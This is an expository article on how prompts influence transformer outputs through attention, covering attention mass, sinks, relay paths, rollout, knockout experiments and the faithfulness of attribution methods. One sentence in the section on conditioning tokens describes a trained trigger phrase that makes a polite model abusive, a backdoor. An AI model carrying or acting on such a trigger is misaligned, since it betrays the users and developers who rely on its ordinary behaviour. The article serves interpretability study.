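# Attention from response tokens to prompt tokens, and whether it explains how prompts influence language models

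## How a prompt can influence a response inside a transformer

A large language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. The surrounding software picks one piece, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The text supplied at the start is the prompt, and what the model adds is the response. Changing the prompt changes the response, sometimes drastically. One extra sentence at the top can turn an English answer into a French one, or into a refusal. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks in which an operation called attention lets the computation at one place in the text use information from earlier places. This suggests that a prompt works because the response attends to it, but that explanation can mean several things, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of a transformer's parts.

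### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token occupies a numbered position. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96). A layer contains an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that transforms one vector at a time. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus all the updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself but lets later layers use what earlier layers added. After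 the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. From the vector $h_i$ at position $i$, which the model first rescales, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the key to a label for the information available at a position and the value to the content itself; the query plays the part of a search term. For position $t$, the head then computes

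$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i .$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which turns a set of scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The share $a_{ti}$ is the attention weight that position $t$ gives to token $i$, and "attending" to a token means only giving it weight in this sum. The attention mass on a group of tokens, such as a system prompt, is the sum of their attention weights. The output $o_t$ goes into the residual stream at $t$.

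Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, and their scores are 2, 0 and 0. The softmax gives the first token a weight of about 0.79 and the other two a combined weight of 0.21. If a fourth token arrives with a score of 2, the first token's weight drops to 0.44, even though its score has not changed. Attention weights always sum to 1, so each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own.

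A token's contribution to the head's output is its attention weight times its transformed value, $a_{ti} W_O v_i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two factors are separable, with queries and keys determining which tokens a head draws on and the value and output matrices determining what it moves from them. A head can therefore put most of its weight on a token and move almost no information from it. A familiar example is an attention sink, a token (often the first in the text) that receives a lot of attention but contributes little specific information.

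The condition $i \le t$ in the formula is the causal mask, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The response therefore cannot change the vectors computed for the prompt, so in practice the software computes the prompt's keys and values once, stores them, and reuses them for every new token. Each prompt token has one key-value pair for each head in each layer, though some designs let several heads share a pair. These pairs stay fixed as the response grows, but how much each new position draws on them varies.

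### Kinds of conditioning tokens

Conditioning tokens are tokens placed in the context to shape the response. An early and very explicit version is the control code. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on sequences that each began with a code for their source, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. At generation time the user picks the code. Given the opening words "A knife", the code Horror yields a scene with a scream in it, and Reviews yields "is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a star rating. For part of the training data the code was the web address of the document, so users could later invent an address to set a topic or a date. Keskar and colleagues write the model's task as

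$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c),$$

where $c$ is the code, $x_i$ the $i$-th token of the text and $x_{<i}$ the tokens before it. The code appears in every factor, the five-hundredth as much as the first. That is a statement of dependence, and it leaves open how the code gets to the five-hundredth token.

The other kinds of prompt also reach the attention heads as entries in the store of keys and values. A system prompt is standing text that a developer puts before the user's conversation, such as "Answer only in French." An instruction is a request within the conversation, such as "Summarise this letter in two sentences." A soft prompt is a short run of vectors, perhaps twenty, that the model receives instead of words, in the positions where token embeddings would go. Training adjusts these vectors directly until the model does some task, like sorting film reviews into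 favourable and unfavourable. A trigger phrase is a string that training has tied to a particular behaviour, for instance a nonsense word that makes an otherwise polite model abusive.

### Why attention carries the influence by construction

The equations for one layer, in the form given by Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, already contain the main argument:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{1:i}), \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde h_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h_i).$$

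The attention term takes in the vectors of positions 1 to $i$, while the MLP term takes in only the vector at $i$. *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) likewise says that the MLP processes each token without mixing information between tokens. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) adds that attention has already shaped the vectors the MLP works on, so the MLP can do a good deal with information from other positions. Normalisation, the rescaling step, also works on one position at a time, so only attention moves information between positions.

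Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, and therefore no attention. The model embeds each token and converts it directly into a prediction of the next one. At best, it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, so a system prompt twenty tokens back would not affect its next token.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, turned the informal argument into a theorem. They asked how much a head's output at position $t$ changes when the vector at an earlier position $s$ changes slightly. Their answer amounts to

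$$\Delta o_t \approx a_{ts}\, W_O \bigl[\, \Delta v_s + \Delta z_{ts}\,(v_s - \bar o_t) \,\bigr],$$

where $\Delta v_s$ is the resulting change in the value at $s$, $\Delta z_{ts}$ the resulting change in the score that the softmax receives for $s$, and $\bar o_t$ the weighted average of the values. A change at $s$ can act in two ways. It can alter the value that the head moves, which is the first term in the brackets, or it can alter the key and so redistribute the head's attention, which is the second. The weight $a_{ts}$ multiplies both. Chaining this result through the layers, Xu and colleagues proved that if no sequence of attention links leads from a piece of the prompt to a position in the output, a small change to that piece has no effect there. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for machine-verified mathematics.

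The claim that attention carries the prompt's influence is true of a standard transformer, but it rules out almost nothing. A softmax never returns exactly zero, so every head gives every visible token some weight, and a chain of links from prompt to response always exists unless the model's design cuts it. A sliding-window layer, for example, sets the weights on tokens beyond a certain distance to zero. Even this weak claim is false for hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers that carry a running summary of the text from token to token. Xu and colleagues show that a prompt token can erase part of that summary and so influence what follows, even if later positions draw very little on the token itself.

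### The direct path, the relay path and the text itself

Suppose a system prompt reads "Answer only in French", the user asks "What is the capital of Australia?", and the model has so far written "La capitale de l'Australie est". The model computes the next token at the position of "est". Information from the instruction can reach that position in more than one way.

On the direct path, an attention head at "est" gives weight to the word "French" in the system prompt and adds that word's contribution to the residual stream. People usually picture this when they say a model is attending to its instructions.

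The relay path goes through another token. The user's question comes after the system prompt, so its tokens can attend to the system prompt too. A head in layer 5 might move information about French from the system prompt to the question mark, and a head in layer 12 might then attend from "est" to the question mark. The instruction could therefore influence the response even if the attention weight from "est" to the system prompt were negligible at every layer. Elhage and colleagues distinguish cases where an earlier head changes the value that a later head moves from cases where it changes the later head's queries or keys, and therefore where that head attends. A relayed instruction could thus direct attention to a third token without itself being copied into the response.

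*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) defines the distinction exactly. The output of an attention block is a sum over source tokens. Terms whose source is a prompt token are direct, and terms whose source is a later token that already carries prompt information are relay. The first layer has no relay, because later tokens enter it as bare embeddings, which are the same whatever the prompt was. Xiang counts only tokens after the whole prompt as relays. When the conditioning tokens are just the opening part of the prompt, as with a system prompt, the rest of the prompt can relay their information too, and "relay" covers both cases here.

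The third way is through the text already generated. Once the response has begun "La capitale de", a model could continue in French even if the system prompt were deleted, since French text is usually followed by more French text. Xiang separates the interior of the model, meaning the residual stream, from the exterior, meaning the generated text that any reader could inspect, and observes that only the interior counts as a memory of the prompt. The exterior channel carries only the identity of the chosen tokens, each of which starts again at the bottom of the stack as a plain embedding. But its influence lasts and compounds because, as Zhu and Zhu point out, a change in the early tokens becomes context for all the later ones. The layerless model has this channel too, since the last word of the prompt affects the first word of the response, which affects the second.

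All three ways use attention somewhere in an ordinary transformer, but the response attends to the conditioning tokens only on the direct path. Someone who added up the attention mass on "Answer only in French" would therefore detect only that path.

### Route, measure and control

The supposition that prompts work through attention therefore splits into three questions, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

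The natural way to test whether a prompt influences a response through direct attention from response tokens to the conditioning tokens is an attention knockout, which blocks chosen tokens from attending to chosen others and records what changes in the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. If the direct path and a relay through other tokens each carry the instruction, blocking either one may change nothing. An experimenter who blocked only the direct path would then wrongly conclude that it had not carried the instruction.

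The long dispute over attention as explanation depends on whether the size of an attention weight tracks the size of the influence. Xu and colleagues keep their theorem out of this dispute by claiming only that information flows, not that it matters. They also prove that the weight alone neither guarantees influence nor rules it out. For any pattern of attention, including one with nearly all the weight on a single token, there are heads whose output does not respond to that token because their value and output matrices cancel.

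A prompt can also affect the output through a head that gives it very little attention weight. For example, a head that responds to language instructions might give almost no weight to the system prompt "Answer in any language" but much more if the prompt is changed to "Answer only in French". The content of the prompt determines the outcome in both cases, even though the weight is close to zero in the first. Xu and colleagues construct a head of this sort in which a token has a weight of about two billionths, and changing that token flips the model's output.

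The control question is whether changing the weight changes the behaviour. An attention boost tests this by raising the weight on chosen tokens during generation. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) separate this question from the measure question using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung concerns whether A correlates with B, the next concerns whether changing A changes B, and evidence from the lower rung is not enough to support claims on the higher one. In their example, if altering some internal activity makes a model refuse, this shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not yet that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. Similarly, a boost that makes a model follow its system prompt more closely does not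 establish that the model ordinarily follows it by attending to it that much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects several definitions of "mechanism". An undemanding one requires only organised parts that are together responsible for a phenomenon. The philosopher James Woodward's requires that the rule describing each part keep holding when someone intervenes on that part. For prompts, we need a definition close to Woodward's. Attention to the conditioning tokens counts as the mechanism of a prompt's effect if it is a cause of the response and intervening on it has predictable results, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones.

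The intervention must also be "surgical", able to affect the outcome only through the cause under test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues for this requirement with two examples. A barometer's reading correlates with storms, but moving the needle doesn't cause one. In a drug trial without a placebo, patients may recover because they were given a pill, regardless of what it contained.

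The effects of changing attention weights are hard to interpret because the weights must sum to 1. Suppose an intervention raises a head's total attention to the system prompt from 0.2 to 0.5 and keeps the proportions among the other tokens the same. Each of those other tokens then loses three-eighths of its weight. If the response changes, the cause may be the increased attention to the system prompt or the reduced attention to the user's question.

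## Measuring attention from response tokens to prompt tokens

Mistral-7B, a small open language model, has 1,024 attention heads. For a 500-token system prompt and a 200-token response, it computes about 102 million attention weights from response tokens to prompt tokens. Every measure in use reduces these weights to a few numbers, and the measures differ in what information they discard.

### Attention mass and its place in a head's output

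The simplest measure is the attention mass on the conditioning tokens. For one head at response position $t$, with $P$ the set of those tokens, it is

$$\pi_t = \sum_{i \in P} a_{ti}.$$

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) defines exactly this sum for the tokens of a system prompt. It has a precise meaning in the head's output. Write $u_i = W_O v_i$ for the transformed value of token $i$, and split the output into a sum over the prompt and a sum over the rest:

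$$o_t = \sum_{i \in P} a_{ti} u_i + \sum_{i \notin P} a_{ti} u_i .$$

Now multiply and divide the left-hand sum by $\pi_t$ and the right-hand sum by $1-\pi_t$. The weights inside each sum then add up to 1, so each sum becomes an average:

$$o_t = \pi_t\, \bar u_P + (1-\pi_t)\, \bar u_R, \qquad \bar u_P = \sum_{i \in P} \frac{a_{ti}}{\pi_t}\, u_i, \qquad \bar u_R = \sum_{i \notin P} \frac{a_{ti}}{1-\pi_t}\, u_i .$$

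The softmax divides every token's exponential by the same total. The rescaled weights in $\bar u_R$ are therefore the ones the head would have computed with the prompt tokens absent, and $\bar u_R$ is what it would then have output. Subtracting gives the prompt's whole effect on this head:

$$o_t - \bar u_R = \pi_t\,(\bar u_P - \bar u_R).$$

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) derived the split for prefix tuning, a kind of soft prompt that supplies trained keys and values to the attention heads. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that the result holds only within one layer, because a prefix in lower layers changes the queries, keys and values in higher layers.

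The formula shows that attention mass alone can't measure the prompt's effect, because the effect also depends on how far the average of the prompt tokens' value vectors is from that of the other tokens.

Mass also grows with the length of the prompt. If a developer pads a system prompt with another hundred words, its mass will usually go up even if no single word gets more attention. Dividing by the number of prompt tokens, $|P|$, corrects for this, and comparing the result with uniform attention makes it readable:

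$$e_t = \frac{\pi_t / |P|}{1/t},$$

where $t$ is also the number of tokens visible at that position. A value of 1 means the prompt gets the share its length would predict. The comparison with uniform attention matters because weights in long contexts look tiny. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) describes a small model with about 5,000 tokens in context, where even attention gives each token a weight of about 0.0002. A head that spent all its attention on the half of the tokens with a matching tag gave each of them only 0.0004.

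A variant looks only at the tokens a head favours. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) takes the smallest set $T$ of tokens that together hold half of a head's attention, and computes

$$c = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T|} \Big/ \frac{|P|}{t}.$$

A score of 3 means that an instruction's tokens appear in the favoured set three times as often as they would by chance. Both corrections work less well when only one word of a long system prompt matters, because the other words dilute its contribution.

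### Averages over heads and layers

Most published figures are averages over heads, layers and response positions. Reducing attention to one number per token lets researchers compare models with different numbers of heads, as *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) does for 67 models. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) averages over the positions in each answer before averaging over prompts, so that a long answer counts no more than a short one.

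Averaging attention over heads hides the differences between them. In the 5,000-token example, two of the four heads concentrated on tokens with the matching tag, one preferred the opposite tag and one was nearly neutral. The average showed only a mild preference for matching tags.

The problem is worse in a large model. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 heads give the system prompt an attention mass of 0.5 and the other 990 give it 0.02, for an average of 0.0248. If the ten heads stop attending to the prompt, the average falls to 0.0198. It would fall by about the same amount if the other 990 each lost a quarter of their mass instead. Someone who had only the average could not tell these two very different changes apart.

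### Attention sinks

Sinks cause the largest distortion in attention readings. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that on a typical prompt Llama 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker in front of the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that on short natural texts, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in the older GPT2-XL gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. Most heads still had a sink when the text was a string of random tokens, so the first token's meaning can't explain the sinks.

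The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is useful to the head. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key vector points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which gives the token a high score. Its value vector is much smaller than average, so a head can put weight there while adding little to its output. When they trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, no sinks formed.

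Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token. The beginning-of-sequence token has the smallest value vector in the text, so the head adds little when it attends there. They argue that this protects the model from mixing its tokens together too much. Swapping "greatest" for "best" disturbed the vectors of other tokens far more when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token.

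Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, report that delimiters and words with little meaning, like the first token, can become sinks.

Sinks complicate measurements of attention to a system prompt, because the system prompt is where they form. Leaving out the beginning-of-sequence token doesn't help. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), a model without one turns whatever token comes first into a sink within two layers. High measured attention to the system prompt may then be mostly attention to its first token, from heads that are doing nothing. The favoured-set score can instead understate attention to the instruction. If a sink outside the instruction holds 0.7 of a head's weight, the smallest set of tokens holding half the weight is the sink alone, so the instruction scores zero.

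Sinks also make different models hard to compare. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a learned gate that can shrink a head's output, and the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, described in *Heads of Security* (2026), each head has a learned sink score that belongs to no token. The softmax gives this score a share of the attention, which the model discards, so the weights on the actual tokens add up to less than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that such a sink is equivalent to multiplying all the ordinary weights of a head by one factor between 0 and 1. This doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, but their weights are no longer on the same scale as in a model without the sink score.

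One remedy is to exclude sinks and compute shares of the remaining attention. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) does this for Mistral-7B and counts sink mass as abstention. A test supports this interpretation, because spreading a head's sink mass evenly over the 64 most recent tokens did more damage than switching the head off at the layers tested. But the paper also excludes the first 64 positions of the text, which suits its purpose but would exclude a short system prompt entirely. Sinks also may not always be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that in models that process images and text, the sink holds structured, global information that shapes the output.

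### Contribution norms

A less arbitrary remedy is to measure what each token adds. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed the length of the contribution vector:

$$\lVert a_{ti}\, u_i \rVert = a_{ti}\, \lVert W_O v_i \rVert .$$

They tested it on BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words and attends in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT gave large attention weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but that token's transformed value vectors were short, which largely cancelled the effect of the large weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation between attention weight and value vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also reduced the influence of common words by giving them short value vectors, while their attention weights hardly differed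 from those of other words.

The two rankings can differ widely. Suppose an attention head at the end of "La capitale de l'Australie est" can attend to only four keys: a sink, the word "French" in the system prompt, "Australia" in the user's question, and the current token, "est".

| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
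| "Australia" | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| "est" | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| "French" | 0.06 | 3 | 0.18 |

Ranking the tokens by contribution instead of attention weight moves "French" from last to first and the sink from first to last. The total attention weight on the system prompt is 0.06 if "French" is its only token, 0.20 if the analyst then drops the sink and rescales the remaining weights, and 0.76 if the sink is the system prompt's first token.

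*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) applies the measure to an instruction about length. It measures how much the prompt token naming the unit of length contributed to each later token through the heads of layer 18. Three heads stood out, and their combined contribution rose smoothly as the sentence approached the requested length and peaked just before it. An average over the whole response would have hidden this pattern.

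The length of a vector doesn't capture its direction, though. Two large contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, or a contribution can point in a direction that later layers don't use. The norm also covers only one layer at a time, so it misses information that reaches a response token through other tokens.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to account for relays by chaining the weights of successive layers. They average the attention matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ of each layer over its heads, then mix it half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the part of each vector that the residual stream passes straight up. Attention rollout multiplies the results together:

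$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \hat A^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat A^{(1)} .$$

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that each entry of $R$ is a sum over paths. Suppose a model has two layers and the tokens are an instruction, a question mark and a response token. The response token gives the instruction a weight of 0.02 in both layers. It gives the question mark 0.5 in layer 2, and the question mark gives the instruction 0.4 in layer 1. After the halving, the path through the question mark contributes 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The response token's direct attention to the instruction contributes 0.01 from layer 2 and about 0.007 from layer 1. Rollout thus assigns the instruction about 0.067, three-quarters of it through the question mark, compared with a raw weight of 0.02 in each layer.

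Attention flow instead treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from the instruction to the response token. A path can carry only as much as its smallest weight allows, so the relay alone could carry 0.2.

Abnar and Zuidema checked both against a blank-out test, which replaces input tokens one by one with a placeholder and records the change in the predicted probability of the right answer. Their model had six layers and predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. At the top layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the blank-out scores, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. For a pretrained model that classified film reviews, they compared the three methods with gradients instead, and none had a correlation above 0.14. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that the evaluation had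 no benchmark independent of the network and that it compared the new methods only with raw attention.

Abnar and Zuidema used a model without a causal mask. They warn that with a causal mask, both methods will favour tokens at the start of the text, where the prompt is, because more positions can attend to them. They recommend normalising for this. Rollout also ignores value vectors, so a chain of attention sinks looks like a major route for information.

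### Gradient-weighted attention

None of the measures so far involves the token the model is about to produce. Gradient-weighted attention does. It starts from the logit, the raw score $z_y$ that the model gives a candidate next token $y$ before turning scores into probabilities, and works out how fast that score would change if the head's output changed slightly. Multiplying this gradient by a token's contribution gives

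$$H_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \left(\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial o_t}\right)^{\!\top} a_{ti}\, u_i \right).$$

The formula is essentially that of Grad-ELLM, a method from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026). Huang and Chan add up the scores over selected layers, and they replace the softmax weights with rescaled query–key scores because they found the softmax too peaked. A contribution now counts only if it pushes towards $y$.

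So the result depends heavily on the choice of $y$. In the running example, the next word is "Canberra", which is spelled the same in English and French. The gradient for "Canberra" might attribute no influence to the instruction "Answer only in French", even though the instruction determined every earlier word. An analyst would need to look at a token where the two languages differ, such as "La" at the start of the answer.

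### Attention knockout

Mass, contribution norms, rollout and flow are all observations: they describe one run of the model as it happened. A gradient predicts the result of a very small change, but the analyst still makes no change. Attention knockout is an intervention. (Giving a model two different prompts with the same continuation is another, though it changes the whole prompt at once and so does not isolate attention.)

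In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked position $t$ from attending to token $i$ by adding $-\infty$ to the score before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. They did this in every head of a window of neighbouring layers, using GPT-2 (48 layers, a window of nine) and GPT-J (28 layers, a window of five). They then measured how much the probability of the right answer fell on prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". Blocking the last position from the tokens of the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking it from the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the peak in earlier layers. This is direct evidence that attention carries information from both sets of words to the last position,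 and that it carries the subject's information in later layers.

In the decomposition, knocking out the whole prompt sets $\pi_t$ to zero and moves one head's output from $o_t$ to $\bar u_R$. The prompt's weight goes to the remaining tokens in proportion to the weight they already had. In the four-key example, knocking out "French" raises the other contributions by about 6%, which is harmless, but knocking out the sink multiplies the other three by 3.3. Knocking out a system prompt that includes the sink could therefore ruin the response even if the prompt's instructions had no influence.

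Blocking attention can also create new sinks. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) produced sinks at positions they chose by altering the attention mask. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* notes that cutting a token off from everything before it is enough to create one. Cutting the user's message off from the system prompt to close the relay path would isolate the message's first token in this way, and could turn it into a sink. The safer design leaves the existing sink visible to every token.

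A knockout therefore needs controls, and Khan, P and Shaik (2026) ran an unusually full set in *Deneb-Vritra*. Their model, Laya, is a small classifier that receives each answer option as a name and a description with a marker token in front, and scores the option at its marker. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version followed the name in 66.9% of 320 cases. Blocking attention from the markers to their options' names in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16.2%.

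Several checks support that result. Accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at 90%, so the knockout had not just broken the model. Blocking the markers from the question, the text or the other options changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any window of four layers. The effect also held for two types of question that were not used to choose the layers. Single-layer knockouts had a smaller effect, at most 41 points, which suggests that several layers pick up the name redundantly.

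Khan and colleagues also checked whether attention mass predicted the damage. Across windows of layers, the rank correlation was 0.73, although there were only 13 windows and they overlapped. Across the 448 individual heads, the correlation between a head's mass on the name and the effect of disabling it was 0.01. Redundancy may explain part of this, since disabling one of many heads that do the same job changes little. Still, choosing heads by their attention to the prompt would not have helped here to find the ones that matter individually. The model uses bidirectional attention and generates no text, so these figures may not carry over to chatbots.

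### Testing attributions for faithfulness

Attribution methods give each prompt token a score for its influence on the output, and many build on the measures above. A method is faithful if its scores match the tokens' actual influence. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows the true influence of each token in an ordinary prompt.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, presented in 2025, built prompts where they thought they did know. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long irrelevant essay, asked for the password, and confirmed that the model got it right. The score of a method is its hit ratio:

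$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{scores on system prompt, secret and question}}{\text{scores on all tokens}} .$$

Six existing methods did badly. On Mistral-7B, the best reached 20.4% in prompts of 1,000 tokens and 5.6% in prompts of 10,000 tokens, where over 90% of the total score went to the essay. Much of that went to function words, punctuation and sentence breaks.

The figure needs the same correction for length as attention mass. In the 10,000-token prompts, the relevant tokens made up only 0.72% of the text but received 5.6% of the score, so on average each got about eight times as much as an irrelevant token. The method was roughly right about which tokens were relevant, but its scores included a lot of accumulated noise.

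The alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), intervenes on attention. It adds a bias $\alpha_i$ to the score of each prompt token $i$, the same in all heads and layers, and searches for the biases that minimise

$$-\log p_{\alpha}(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i).$$

The left-hand term rewards making the target token $y$ more likely given the prompt $x$. The right-hand term is a penalty that discourages raising tokens needlessly, where $\lambda$ sets its strength and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. The learned biases are the attribution scores. ABO reached 45% on Mistral-7B at 1,000 tokens and 15% at 10,000, which is much better than its rivals but still mostly wrong by this standard. It also did best in a pruning test. With the lowest-scoring 95% of tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of questions correctly, compared with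 36.2% for the best competing method.

ABO's scores measure control, meaning how much changing the attention to a token would change the response, so a token can score highly even if the model paid it little attention. The paper relies on this in one demonstration, which used 50 arithmetic problems that a model had got wrong by overlooking a word. When the team raised the attention to that word by hand, the model got 45 of them right.

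Other tests change the input according to the scores and measure the effect on the output. Huang and Chan examined two such tests, which randomly blank out words. The sufficiency test is more likely to keep words with high scores, so the output should stay the same if the scoring method is good. The comprehensiveness test is more likely to blank out those words, so the output should change. They found that methods with higher average scores kept more words, which is a serious flaw. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept about 20. The random scores did better on sufficiency, at 0.132 compared with 0.09 or less for those methods.

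Their correction raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words. They also distinguish two versions of the test. In one, the model recomputes its attention on the damaged text. In the other, the experimenter holds the original attention weights fixed, so only the content the tokens supply changes. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with recomputed attention.

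With the correction, raw attention from the last layer beat random scores on sufficiency for both models (0.493 to 0.427 on one and 0.461 to 0.365 on the other). On comprehensiveness, it did about as well as random scores (0.768 against 0.779 and 0.507 against 0.499). Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one it beat random scores by only 0.021. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

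## Text classifiers whose attention weights were replaced

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output developed in 2019 and concerned models much smaller than today's chatbots. Researchers often shaded the most attended words in a text and presented those words as the reason for the model's answer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether this practice was justified.

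Most of their models sorted texts into two classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, or hospital discharge summaries with and without a diagnosis of diabetes. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions while carrying a running state, turns each word $t$ into a vector $h_t$. A single attention layer gives every word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model computes the probability of the positive class from the weighted average:

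$$\hat y = \sigma\Bigl(\theta^\top \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t\Bigr).$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

### Swapping the weights

If attention weights show which words matter, they should rank words roughly as other measures of importance do. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. On film reviews from IMDb, τ between attention and gradients averaged about 0.44, so the rankings agreed on about 72% of pairs. Across all the datasets, which also included question answering, the averages ranged from −0.02 to 0.49. Gradients and leave-one-out scores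 agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

The agreement between attention and gradients depended heavily on the encoder. It rose to between 0.50 and 0.79 when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that transforms each word separately.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models while holding everything else fixed, including the vectors $h_t$. For a review that called a film a waste of time, the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was favourable, and "waste" was prominent among the attended words. Shuffling the weights at random 100 times changed that probability by a median of 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In this review, the search shifted the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed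 at 0.01. For many texts, the difference between the original and adversarial weights was close to the maximum on a scale from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap.

Patients with diabetes were an exception. A word like "diabetic" is nearly enough to determine the diagnosis, and moving attention away from such words did change the output.

### Why so many weightings give the same answer

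The equation shows why replacements are easy to find. Write $s_t = \theta^\top h_t$ for the score of word $t$, so that

$$\hat y = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Bigr).$$

The model reduces the tokens' scores to one number, their weighted average, as Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) pointed out in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Any weights that give the same average give exactly the same prediction. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and their weights have to satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for the average score. The weights can therefore vary in 177 independent directions without changing the prediction.

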